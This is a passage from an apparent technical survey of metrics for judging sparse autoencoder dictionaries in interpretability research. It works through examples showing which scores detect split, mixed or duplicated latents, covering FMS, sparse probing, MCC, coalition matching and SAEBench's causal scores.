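(Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. That would put almost every latent near zero, whereas their best latents reach 1.00, so the weighted average in their description must be what they computed.)

They checked the score against people's judgments with 1,000 questions, each showing the top images for two latents. On 79% of the questions, a majority of three participants chose the higher-scoring latent as the more focused one. Agreement was about 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and above 90% when they were far apart.

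The score satisfies homogeneity in ordinary cases, but it can violate completeness by favoring a dictionary that splits one concept across several latents. Suppose a latent is active on many photos of two dog breeds in equal numbers, and the similarity is 0.8 within a breed and 0.6 between breeds. About half of the pairs are of the same breed, so the latent scores 0.7, while separate latents for the two breeds would score 0.8 each. If the reference list has only "dog", the split dictionary is worse on completeness but scores higher. If the latent were instead active on dogs and cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each category and 0.1 between them, splitting it would raise the score from 0.45 to 0.8, as homogeneity requires. The score rises in both cases because it doesn't use a list of concepts, which would be needed to identify "dog" as one concept and dogs and cars as two.

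Pach and colleagues' results show this tendency for narrow latents to score higher. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on photos of plants and animals, with five nested levels matched in size to the levels of the biological classification. The average score rose from 0.06 at the broadest level to 0.24 at the narrowest. In another test, expanding the dictionary from the size of the original layer to four times that size raised the average from 0.16 to 0.23, but at 64 times the average fell to 0.13. Stricter sparsity had a larger effect. Reducing the number of active latents per image from 50 to one raised the average from 0.07 to 0.37, but lowered the share of variance the SAE explained from 75% to 31%.

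The score also depends on which image model measures similarity. Neurons in the original network average 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace such differences to how close together a model's vectors are; in CLIP, for example, even unrelated images have an average similarity of 0.52. They propose measuring the similarity of two images by dividing the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one.

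This change lets a score for one latent reflect a fault in another. For example, if four photos all activate a "dog" latent and an "animal" latent, every pair shares both, so each latent scores 1. If the dictionary splits "dog" into two latents with two photos each, photos from different halves share only one of three latents, for a similarity of 1/3. The halves still score 1, but "animal" drops to 0.56 and the average to 0.85. The score satisfies completeness here only because another latent covers both halves. Without "animal", both dictionaries would average 1. Copying a latent can raise the score, because images that share the latent then have one more latent in common.

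### Separability of concepts

A latent might respond to several concepts but at different strengths. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that we may still consider such a latent monosemantic, because its strength reveals which concept is present. For *k* concepts, let *f*ᵢ be the distribution of the latent's strength on concept *i*, and let *M* be the average of these distributions. Their score is a normalised Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart the distributions are:

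$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

*H* is entropy, as before. *D* is 0 if the latent behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. It is also set to 1 for any latent that is active on only one concept. The score is the plain average of *D* over latents. On encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, the average was 0.41 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, 0.62 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.68 for one with about 65,000.

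With two concepts on the list, a latent that is equally strong on both scores 0, and separating it gives two latents that each score 1. But if its strength is about 1 on Socrates and about 3 on Los Angeles, it already scores 1 and the comparison is a tie. Completeness is also a tie, because each half of a split latent is active on only one concept and scores 1 by definition. If the average includes lower scores, the additional 1 from the split raises it, and the comparison is again reversed.

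The special rule for latents with a single concept can change a score greatly. If the distributions include tokens on which the latent is inactive, the formula alone gives 0.31 to an on-off latent for one of 14 classes, and 0.51 to a latent that is active on seven of them. The rule raises the first score to 1. But if the first latent activated even once on another class, the rule would no longer apply, and that latent would score lower than the one active on seven classes.

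### Looking beyond the best latent

The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) is computed for each concept instead of each latent. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, start with texts that either contain the concept or don't, and train a decision tree to tell them apart from the latents' activations. Let *a*₀ be the accuracy of the best single latent, and *a*₁ the accuracy of the best one that remains after removing it. Let *c*ᵢ be the accuracy with *i* latents added to the best one, up to the number *n* that makes the classification nearly perfect. Then

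$$\text{local} = 2(a_0 - a_1) \qquad \text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0)$$

$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}$$

The local part is high if no other latent can replace the best one, and the global part is high if adding other latents to the best one helps little. The final score is the average over concepts.

To test the constraints, suppose that half of the texts contain the concept and the others activate none of the latents involved.

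| Latents for the concept | *a*₀ | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clean latent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two latents, each covering half | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Two copies of a clean latent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One latent mixed with a concept that isn't in the texts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FMS satisfies completeness by a wide margin, penalises duplicates, and satisfies size versus quantity. In the example with one concept of five tokens and four concepts of two tokens each, splitting the four small concepts gives an average of 0.43, while removing one token from the large concept gives 0.94. Each concept has equal weight, so damage to four of them lowers the average more than a small error in one.

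Despite its name, FMS can fail to detect mixing. A latent that is active on both Socrates and Los Angeles predicts Socrates perfectly if none of the other texts mentions Los Angeles, so it ties with the separate latents. If Los Angeles appears in half of the other texts, *a*₀ falls to 0.75 and the mixed latent scores lower than the separate ones. The result for the rag-bag pair also depends on the other texts, because a stray activation doesn't lower the score if those texts don't include the stray item.

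Härle and colleagues tested three kinds of concept: toxic comments, Shakespearean English and 24 types of private information. An ordinary SAE averaged 0.27, and a version trained with labels for these same concepts averaged 0.52. The local part of the ordinary SAE's score averaged 0.02, so removing the best latent made little difference. This could be a sign of splitting, but it might also be reasonable for a dictionary to have separate latents for "thou" and "hath" and none for Shakespearean style. Härle and colleagues make a similar point about toxicity, which they suggest dividing into concepts such as hate speech and profanity.

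*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to image classifiers that predict named concepts as an intermediate step. Its "purity" score is a concept's agreement with its best-matching predictor minus its agreement with the second best. If two predictors each cover half of a concept, they agree with it equally well and the score is zero, whereas their mean purity would be 1.

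### Rating latents or rating dictionaries

Most of these scores were designed to rate individual latents, so it may seem unfair to fault them for missing a split. Someone who wants to steer a model needs one good latent. When Pach and colleagues increased the strength of a "pencil" latent in the image encoder of a multimodal model, the model's love poem turned into a poem about pencils. Duplicates or splits elsewhere in the dictionary make little difference for that use.

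But researchers also use the averages to compare whole dictionaries. Pach and colleagues say that aggregating their score over a layer can show the overall quality of what an SAE has learned, and Härle and colleagues want a metric for ranking SAEs. *Beyond the Hard Budget* uses mean purity and mean MonoSemanticity as its main evidence that a training penalty makes SAEs more interpretable.

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) is better protected because it reports absorption and other metrics alongside automated interpretability. But a second metric helps less when the average reverses the ranking of two dictionaries than when it ties them. Splitting a dictionary's best latents raises its score on one metric and lowers it on the other, which looks like a genuine tradeoff. Averaging over a fixed list of concepts, as FMS does, avoids this problem because splitting a latent doesn't add another score to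 the average.

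## Scores that match features to known concepts

FMS and several other scores start from a list of concepts and identify the latents that represent each one. They differ in how many latents may represent a concept and in whether they compare activations or directions. These choices determine which faults each score can detect.

### The best latent for each concept

The simplest approach scores each concept by the highest F1 of any latent, then averages these scores over concepts to score the dictionary. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of tokens activating the latent that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that activate the latent). This is the best-match F measure from clustering, except that every concept has the same weight.

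As in clustering, best-match F1 can miss repairs that don't involve the best-matching latent. Suppose a concept has six tokens, and three pure latents cover four, one and one of them. The largest latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/6, so the concept scores 0.8. Joining the two single-token latents repairs part of the split and raises BCubed recall from 0.50 to 0.56. Best-match F1 stays at 0.8 because the largest latent hasn't changed, so it fails completeness, which requires the score to rise. The score does rise when a repair involves the best latent. For example, joining two equal halves of a concept raises F1 from 0.67 to 1.

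### Dictionaries built from labels

An F1 of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing what a good dictionary would achieve. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) therefore build a good dictionary from labels and use it as a standard. They study how GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

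To find the direction for each value of an attribute, such as "the single name is Mary", they average the activations of all sentences with that value and subtract the overall average. Adding a sentence's three directions to the overall average gives a reconstruction of its activation. To change John to Mary, they subtract the direction for John and add the one for Mary. They then check whether the model predicts the same next word as it does when given the activation from a real sentence with that change.

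To run this test on an SAE, Makelov and colleagues had to decide which latents to edit. They thought it too demanding to expect a single latent for "John", since several latents might each represent the name in a different context. They therefore searched for the best edit that removed or added at most *k* latents in total, usually two.

Because of this flexibility, the test misses some splits. If one latent represents "Mary" when she comes first and another when she comes second, only one of them is active in any sentence, so a single swap still works and the dictionary scores the same as one with a single "Mary" latent. Duplicates score worse, because when two copies of each name latent are active at half strength, a single swap moves the activation only halfway. The test also detects a latent that mixes "John" and "Mary", because the same latent is active before and after the edit and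 swapping it for itself changes nothing.

A dictionary could score well without separating names from order if it had a latent for every combination of the two, since one swap would then replace everything about the sentence. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues also measure how much of the reconstruction the removed latents account for.

Standard SAEs did much worse on these edits than the supervised dictionary, even when trained on sentences from the task. The newer gated and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary's performance. SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions did significantly worse than trained ones.

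Makelov and colleagues also look for an interpretation of each latent by computing its F1 against many sets of sentences and keeping the best match. Many latents scored above 0.8. But the sets include intersections and unions of attribute values, as well as single values. A latent for "Mary when she comes first" can score 1 as an intersection, and a latent for "John or Mary" can score 1 as a union, so a high F1 here doesn't rule out splitting or mixing. They describe this part of the work as exploratory. More generally, someone has to identify the right attributes first, which was feasible here because the sentences follow a template and researchers had already studied the task closely.

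### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. A *k*-sparse probe is limited to *k* units. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used such probes to search seven language models for neurons that represent any of more than 100 concepts. Trying every combination of *k* neurons is usually infeasible, so most methods rank neurons individually, for example by how much each neuron's average activation differs between texts with and without the concept.

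*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied the idea to SAEs by training a probe on each latent separately for 61 classification tasks and keeping the best latent for each task. Karvonen and colleagues select the one, two or five latents with the largest difference in average activation and train a probe on those. They focus on the results for one latent, because a person reading the dictionary would want one latent per concept. Their tasks come from five datasets and include recognising languages, professions and topics.

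SAEBench later added a larger version, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets collected in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The tasks include telling whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes trained on SAE features do better than probes trained on the original activations. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. Including them didn't help on average when data were scarce or unbalanced either. In direct comparisons,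 SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression when labels were noisy, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that such results depend on the baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined activations from all the tokens in a text, SAEs seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank once ordinary probes could combine tokens too. The survey adds that positive results from other studies need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues' results, because the studies used different classifiers and ways of selecting latents.

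The number of latents in the probe matters more for comparing dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary splits a concept into equal parts, each with its own latent. Half of the test examples contain the concept, and the other half activate none of these latents. A probe with *k* latents can recognise any example that activates at least one of them, but it misses the concept's other examples.

| Latents that share the concept | Accuracy, *k* = 1 | Accuracy, *k* = 2 | Accuracy, *k* = 5 |
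|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A probe with *k* latents therefore gives the same score to one clean latent and to any split of it into at most *k* parts. With *k* = 1, probing detects even splits but, like best-match F1, misses whether the smaller latents are joined. In the six-token example, its accuracy is 0.83 either way. It handles size versus quantity correctly at *k* = 1, where splitting four two-token concepts lowers average accuracy to 0.80 and removing one token from a five-token concept lowers it only to 0.98. At *k* = 2, both dictionaries score 1.

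Extra latents can also hide mixing. Suppose one latent is active on Socrates and Los Angeles, another is active on Los Angeles alone, and half of the examples without Socrates mention Los Angeles. A probe for Socrates that uses only the mixed latent is right 75% of the time. With both latents, it can subtract one from the other and be right every time. At *k* = 1, the result depends on the examples without the concept. If none of them mentions Los Angeles, the mixed latent scores 1, as it did on FMS. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that if a probe for politicians is tested against random tokens, few of which are about people, a neuron for "person" will do just as well as one for "politician".

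Results from real SAEs fit this analysis only in part. Chanin ran both versions of the metric on public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On the five original datasets, accuracy with one latent was 0.756 for the smaller SAE and 0.722 for the larger, and with five latents it was 0.871 and 0.852. The gap shrinks, as it would if the larger SAE split concepts more and the extra latents compensated. But on the 113 datasets, both SAEs scored 0.763 with one latent.

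An improvement from adding latents doesn't prove that the concept was split among them. One of the eight latents that Kantamneni and colleagues selected for "living room" was described as responding to objects and materials for scientific experiments. Such a latent may help on the training data without representing any part of the concept.

Probing scores don't depend on the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE, probing accuracy with five latents stayed at 0.86 because the probe's input activations hadn't changed.

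### Matching against features that are known

On artificial data, a score can use every true feature and its direction. *SynthSAEBench* places its 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions and arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a feature can be present only if its parent is. An average activation contains about 34 features. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real language models are probably also too small to hold every feature.

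The first of its two main scores is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which despite its name compares directions. It pairs latents with features so that no latent or feature is used twice and the total similarity is as high as possible. With *L* latents and *N* features,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |\cos(d_i, g_j)|$$

where *d*ᵢ is the decoder direction of latent *i* and *g*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*.

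MCC usually satisfies homogeneity. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, while separate latents would have similarities of 1. Whether MCC satisfies completeness depends on whether there are more latents or more features. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for each of three perpendicular features, and one latent is then split into two with the same direction, giving four latents for three features. The pairing uses only one of the two pieces, so both dictionaries have an MCC of 1. If the pieces have somewhat different directions, like the early and late months at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the better piece still has a similarity of 0.89 with the "month" direction.

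If there are more features than latents, every latent must be paired with a feature. The second piece of a split latent is then paired with an unrelated feature, with a similarity close to zero, which lowers MCC. But MCC does not count the features that no latent represents. With surplus latents, MCC therefore reflects missing concepts but may not reflect splits and duplicates, while with surplus features the reverse is true. The standard *SynthSAEBench* setup has surplus features.

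Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the other case with 160 latents and 80 features. MCC against the true features was 0.95, even though several latents could match the same feature about equally well. MCC between two SAEs that differed only in random seed was 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the surplus of latents, which lets each run end up with a different selection of good matches.

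MCC also doesn't depend on when a latent is active. It therefore gives both members of the rag-bag pair the same score if the stray token leaves the directions unchanged, and it gives a latent with the right direction the maximum score even if the latent is active on the wrong tokens.

The second score assigns each latent to the feature nearest to it in direction, computes the F1 between their activation sets, and averages over latents. Missing concepts have no effect on this average, so a dictionary with clean latents for only two of ten concepts scores 1, the same as a dictionary with clean latents for all ten. Each copy of a clean latent also scores 1.

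When F1 is averaged over latents, small pieces affect the score. In the six-token example, the three latents have F1 values of 0.80, 0.29 and 0.29, for a mean of 0.46. Joining the two small ones raises the mean to 0.65. But joining two latents that each cover half of a concept replaces two scores of 0.67 with a single score of 1. In a large dictionary whose other latents average below about 1/3, this lowers the mean, so the split dictionary ranks higher.

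*SynthSAEBench* also scores uniqueness, which can detect splits and duplicates. Uniqueness is the number of different features that are nearest to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. If three latents represent only two features, uniqueness is 2/3.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 on this benchmark despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues had ranked them last of four designs on the benchmark's data at an L0 of 20. Matryoshka's scores drop at low L0, apparently because many latents die, and this drop may explain the disagreement. Its best average F1 was about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features more accurately than the latents do.

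### Coalitions of latents

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match each concept with a group of latents, which they call a coalition. They test SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, on bird photos labelled with 312 attributes such as bill shape, and on everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

Their algorithm builds a coalition in steps:

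1. Find the latent that best matches the images with the concept, using a version of F1 that favours precision.
2. Set aside the images that this latent covers.
3. Find the latent that best matches the images that remain, and add it to the coalition.
4. Stop when another latent no longer raises the F1 of the whole coalition, or when the coalition reaches its limit, normally three.

A coalition counts as active when any of its latents is active. The final score, MATCHScore, is the F1 between each concept and its coalition, averaged over concepts.

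In the six-token example, the coalition starts with the four-token latent and then adds the two small ones, which raises its F1 from 0.80 to 0.91 to 1. Like this three-way split, a concept split into two halves gets a perfect score, so coalition matching fails completeness by a tie. Klotz and colleagues intend this because they want to give credit for the information that the group contains. They point out that an SAE may divide a concept among several specialised latents that each match it poorly but together represent it fully.

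The printed formula for MATCHScore almost certainly contains a misprint. It combines the latents with a logical AND, so a coalition would be active only when all of its latents are. The algorithm uses OR, as does the test on edited images described below. Under AND, two latents that each cover a different half of a concept would score 0 instead of 1, because they are never active together. The reported scores also hold steady or rise as coalitions grow, which would make little sense under AND, because each new latent is chosen to cover images that the others missed.

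Oddly, the paper's example of a coalition, a "striped belly" attribute divided between a latent for stripes and a latent for the belly region, would need AND. Suppose two images show a striped belly, two show stripes elsewhere and two show a plain belly. Each latent is active on four images, and only the two striped bellies activate both. AND would identify the attribute perfectly, while OR would select all six images. The algorithm would choose one of the two latents and stop at an F1 of 0.67, because that latent already covers both striped bellies. It gives full credit when latents divide a concept's images between them, but not when the concept is a combination of two broader ones.

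The next table shows three of these scores for the four pairs of clusterings used earlier, with each cluster treated as a latent's activation set. The score for D₁, the worse dictionary, comes first. The average over latents compares each latent with the concept it overlaps most.

| Constraint | Best latent per concept | Coalition per concept | F1 averaged over latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.68, 0.63 |
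| Completeness | 0.88, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.77 |
| Rag bag | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.64, 0.67 |
| Size versus quantity | 0.73, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.70, 0.87 |

Scoring by coalitions satisfies homogeneity in this example because the coalition for each concept includes the small mixed latent {AB}, which adds a wrong token. Averaging over latents ranks the same pair in the opposite order, because separating {AB} replaces one latent that scores 0.33 with two that score 0.40, and the additional low score lowers the average.

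The reversals on the rag-bag pair come from giving every concept equal weight. Moving the stray token out of the clean latent raises the F1 of concept A by 0.11 but lowers the F1 of four single-token concepts by 0.07 each. If only A were on the list, the scores would be 0.89 and 1.00, in the right order. Lists of concepts for real models rarely include concepts with only one example, so such reversals are probably uncommon in practice.

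If coalitions can grow without limit, a dictionary with a separate latent for every image could reconstruct any concept perfectly, although it has learned nothing general. The limit of three prevents this for all but the smallest concepts. When Klotz and colleagues raised the limit to 20 for one SAE, half of the bird attributes used five latents or fewer, and a few used more than ten. They suggest that the SAE hasn't properly learned attributes that need so many. Reporting the coalition's size next to its F1 would break the tie on completeness, since joining the two small latents in the six-token example reduces the coalition from three latents to two.

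The algorithm ignores how strongly a latent is active. If a latent activates weakly on one concept and strongly on another, Klotz and colleagues think it should score lower, whereas Fereidouni and colleagues would count it as monosemantic.

### Testing matches with edited images

A latent can match a concept's labels for the wrong reason. In one SAE, the latent that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, only two of which clearly contained a ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images by using an image generator to change a single attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After a classifier and people checked the results, 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained.

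For each pair, let *z*ᵢ be 1 if latent *i* is active on the original image and 0 if it isn't, and let *z*ᵢ′ be the same for the edited image. The response of a coalition *S* is

$$\delta_S = \max_{i \in S} z_i' - \max_{i \in S} z_i$$

which is 1 if the coalition switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is the average response of the coalitions for the added attributes minus the average response of those for the removed ones. A perfect dictionary would score 2 on the birds. It would score 1 on the scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

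The score can detect mixing that matters for the edit. If one latent represents both plain and spotted breasts, it is active before and after the edit, so both responses are 0. Splitting a concept among the latents in a coalition doesn't affect the score, because only one member needs to respond. When each concept is matched to a single latent, splitting does lower the score, because the chosen latent misses the images covered by the other pieces.

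TAPAScore doesn't penalise responses to anything other than the edited attribute, so Klotz and colleagues measured these separately. The coalitions for unchanged attributes still switched on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. The researchers call these rates low, but 21% is a lot for an edit meant to change only one attribute. Imperfect edits could explain some of the switching. In a blind recheck, people rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the classifier had passed.

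### Untrained SAEs and dictionary size

Klotz and colleagues also compared several metrics on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE with random weights, and purely random activations. MATCHScore dropped clearly for the untrained and random versions, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The MonoSemanticity score of Pach and colleagues barely changed. FMS distinguished the versions on the scenes but not on the birds. CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in the original model stay close together in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random projections tend to preserve distances, which helps explain this result.

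Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to MonoSemanticity, which rates single latents and wasn't designed to be averaged over a whole SAE. As with the random baselines discussed earlier, passing this check doesn't show that a metric meets the four constraints. For example, coalition matching passes it but can't detect a concept split in two.

Even MATCHScore rises with the size of an untrained dictionary, because more latents mean more chances of an accidental match. To compare sizes, Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE with the same number of latents. They tested sizes from 128 to 4,096 and found that better matches did not always come with better responses to edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of the birds, the adjusted match score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early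 and then fell sharply. On the scenes, most designs matched better as they grew but eventually responded less well to edits.

They recommend moderate sizes, but the evidence is mixed. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and on the birds, Matryoshka SAEs had the highest TAPAScore with the largest dictionaries. Some bird SAEs also reconstructed new images less well at larger sizes, a sign that the larger ones had overfitted a small set of photos. The two scores rose together across the bird SAEs, but on the scenes their correlation was near zero for coalitions and negative for single latents.

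For JumpReLU SAEs on the birds, the adjusted score for the best single latent slowly fell as the dictionaries grew, while the score for coalitions mostly rose. Splitting would produce this pattern, because the pieces together still cover a concept when no single piece covers much of it. A widening gap between the two scores can therefore point to splits that coalition matching alone would miss.

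## Scores based on removing or editing features

Probing and F1 scores depend only on how latents activate. Causal scores also depend on the decoder, because they change some latents and measure the effect on a probe or on the model's answers. SAEBench includes three causal scores meant to measure how well a dictionary separates related concepts: targeted probe perturbation (TPP), spurious correlation removal (SCR) and RAVEL. In May 2026, Chanin audited the suite and advised researchers to stop using TPP and SCR.

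### Targeted probe perturbation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced TPP, which has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for each class in a group, such as five professions, on the language model's activations.
2. Choose one class and rank the latents by how much they contribute to its probe.
3. Set the top *N* latents to zero and measure how much accuracy each probe loses.
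4. Subtract the average loss of the other probes from the loss of the chosen class's probe, and average the result over classes.

The contribution of latent *i* to a probe with weights *P* is

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot P)\,(\bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-})$$

where the last two terms are the latent's average strength on texts that belong to the class and on texts that don't. A latent that is equally active on both contributes nothing. If *A*ⱼ is the accuracy of the probe for class *j*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is its accuracy after removing the latents for class *i*, the score is

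$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{ij}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{ij})$$

(*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) writes it this way. The 2024 paper and SAEBench print the accuracies in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative.)

To test the constraints, suppose that every probe starts with perfect accuracy, that half of its test texts belong to its class, and that it misses such a text once the latent active on it is gone. The highest possible TPP is then 0.5. Now split each concept into *M* equal parts. In the model of splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), the parts keep the original direction and are active on separate inputs, so removing all of them has exactly the same effect as removing the original latent. Removing only *N* of them affects a share *N*/*M* of the texts, which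 gives

$$\text{TPP} = \tfrac{1}{2}\min(1, N/M)$$

| Latents that share each concept | *N* = 1 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Whether TPP rewards completeness therefore depends on *N*. If a concept is split into *N* parts or fewer, TPP gives the split and joined versions the same score. If it is split into more, joining two equal parts raises the score, because the joined latent takes only one of the *N* places. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Makelov and colleagues found a two-valued attribute in GPT-2 Small, the order of the names, spread over at least ten latents. If there were exactly ten equal parts, the split would lower the TPP score at *N* = 5 but not at *N*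 = 20.

A large *N* can even reverse the ranking. Suppose *N* is 2, and the top two latents for accountants are a clean "accountant" latent and one for professional firms, which texts about attorneys also mention. If removing both lowers the accuracy of the accountant probe by 0.50, that of the attorney probe by 0.20, and that of the three other probes by nothing, the average drop outside the accountant probe is 0.05, and the result for accountants is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. If the "accountant" latent is split into two halves that both still rank above the latent for firms, only the halves are removed. If this still lowers the accuracy of the accountant probe by 0.50 and doesn't affect the other probes, the result rises to 0.50.

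TPP falls when a latent mixes two probed classes, because removing the latent for one class also lowers the accuracy of the other class's probe. With five professions and *N* = 1, suppose one latent is active on both accountants and attorneys. Removing it lowers the accuracy of both probes by 0.50. The average accuracy loss of the other classes' probes rises from 0 to 0.05, because two of the 20 pairings of a removed class with another class's probe have a loss of 0.50. TPP therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.45, as homogeneity requires. But if the latent mixes accountants with Los Angeles, the score stays at 0.50, because no probe detects Los Angeles.

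Whether TPP satisfies size versus quantity also depends on *N*. The earlier example has one concept with five tokens and four with two tokens each. With each concept as a class, at *N* = 1 splitting the four small concepts gives a TPP of 0.30 and removing one token from the large concept gives 0.48, which is the order the axiom requires. At *N* = 2 both dictionaries score 0.50.

The right *N* is unknown. In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues increased it until different SAEs had significantly different scores, and called the best choice an open problem. SAEBench, also by Karvonen and colleagues, mainly reports *N* = 20, which they consider a practical number for a person to inspect. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

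### Spurious correlation removal

SCR measures whether removing latents can repair a biased classifier. It automates SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues in which a person chooses the latents to remove. For example, researchers train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it can tell the two groups apart by profession, gender or both. They find the *N* latents that contribute most to a separate probe for gender and set them to zero. Then they test the classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

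$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where *A*_base and *A*_abl are the classifier's accuracy on profession before and after the removal, and *A*_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. The score is negative if the removal makes the classifier worse.

With Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Karvonen and colleagues started from a classifier whose answers matched profession in 72% of the balanced texts and gender in 77%. With the best SAE, removing latents raised the profession match to 91% and lowered the gender match to 52%, close to chance. With Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifier relied mostly on profession, so they removed latents for profession and measured accuracy on gender.

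Splitting affects SCR in the same way as it affects TPP. Suppose the classifier always follows gender, but uses profession correctly once the gender latent is removed. If gender is split equally among *M* latents, removing *N* of them raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.5 + *N*/(2*M*), up to a maximum of 1. SCR is then *N*/*M*, or 1 if *N* is at least *M*.

SCR can also detect when one latent mixes two concepts. Suppose gender appears only in the word "she" and profession only in the word "nurse". With a latent for each word and *N* = 1, removing the "she" latent leaves the classifier with only "nurse", and it scores 1. If one latent is active on both words, removing it leaves the classifier guessing, so accuracy stays at 0.5 and SCR is 0.

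### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) edits latents instead of removing them and looks at the language model's own answers. To change the country the model assigns to Paris from France to Japan, it copies the strengths of some latents from a prompt that mentions Tokyo into the model as it reads "Paris". The Cause score is how often the target attribute changes, so that the model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan". The Isolation score is how often other attributes stay the same, so that the model still says people in Paris speak French. The final disentanglement score is the average of the two.

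SAEBench's version of RAVEL uses cities and Nobel laureates, and chooses which latents to copy by training a mask on 7,000 examples, half for each goal. The mask can select any number of latents, so if a dictionary splits "France" into several, the mask can include them all and make the same edit. RAVEL then gives that dictionary the same score as one with a single "France" latent, and doesn't distinguish the two on completeness. The score would drop only if a test example activated a "France" latent that no training example had activated.

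RAVEL satisfies homogeneity when the mixed concepts are two values of the same attribute. A latent for both France and Japan is equally active on Paris and Tokyo, so copying its strength from one to the other changes nothing and the Cause score falls. RAVEL also detects a latent that carries both country and language. Copying that latent changes both attributes, and leaving it out changes neither. With these two attributes, the average is 0.5 in either case, compared with 1 for separate latents.

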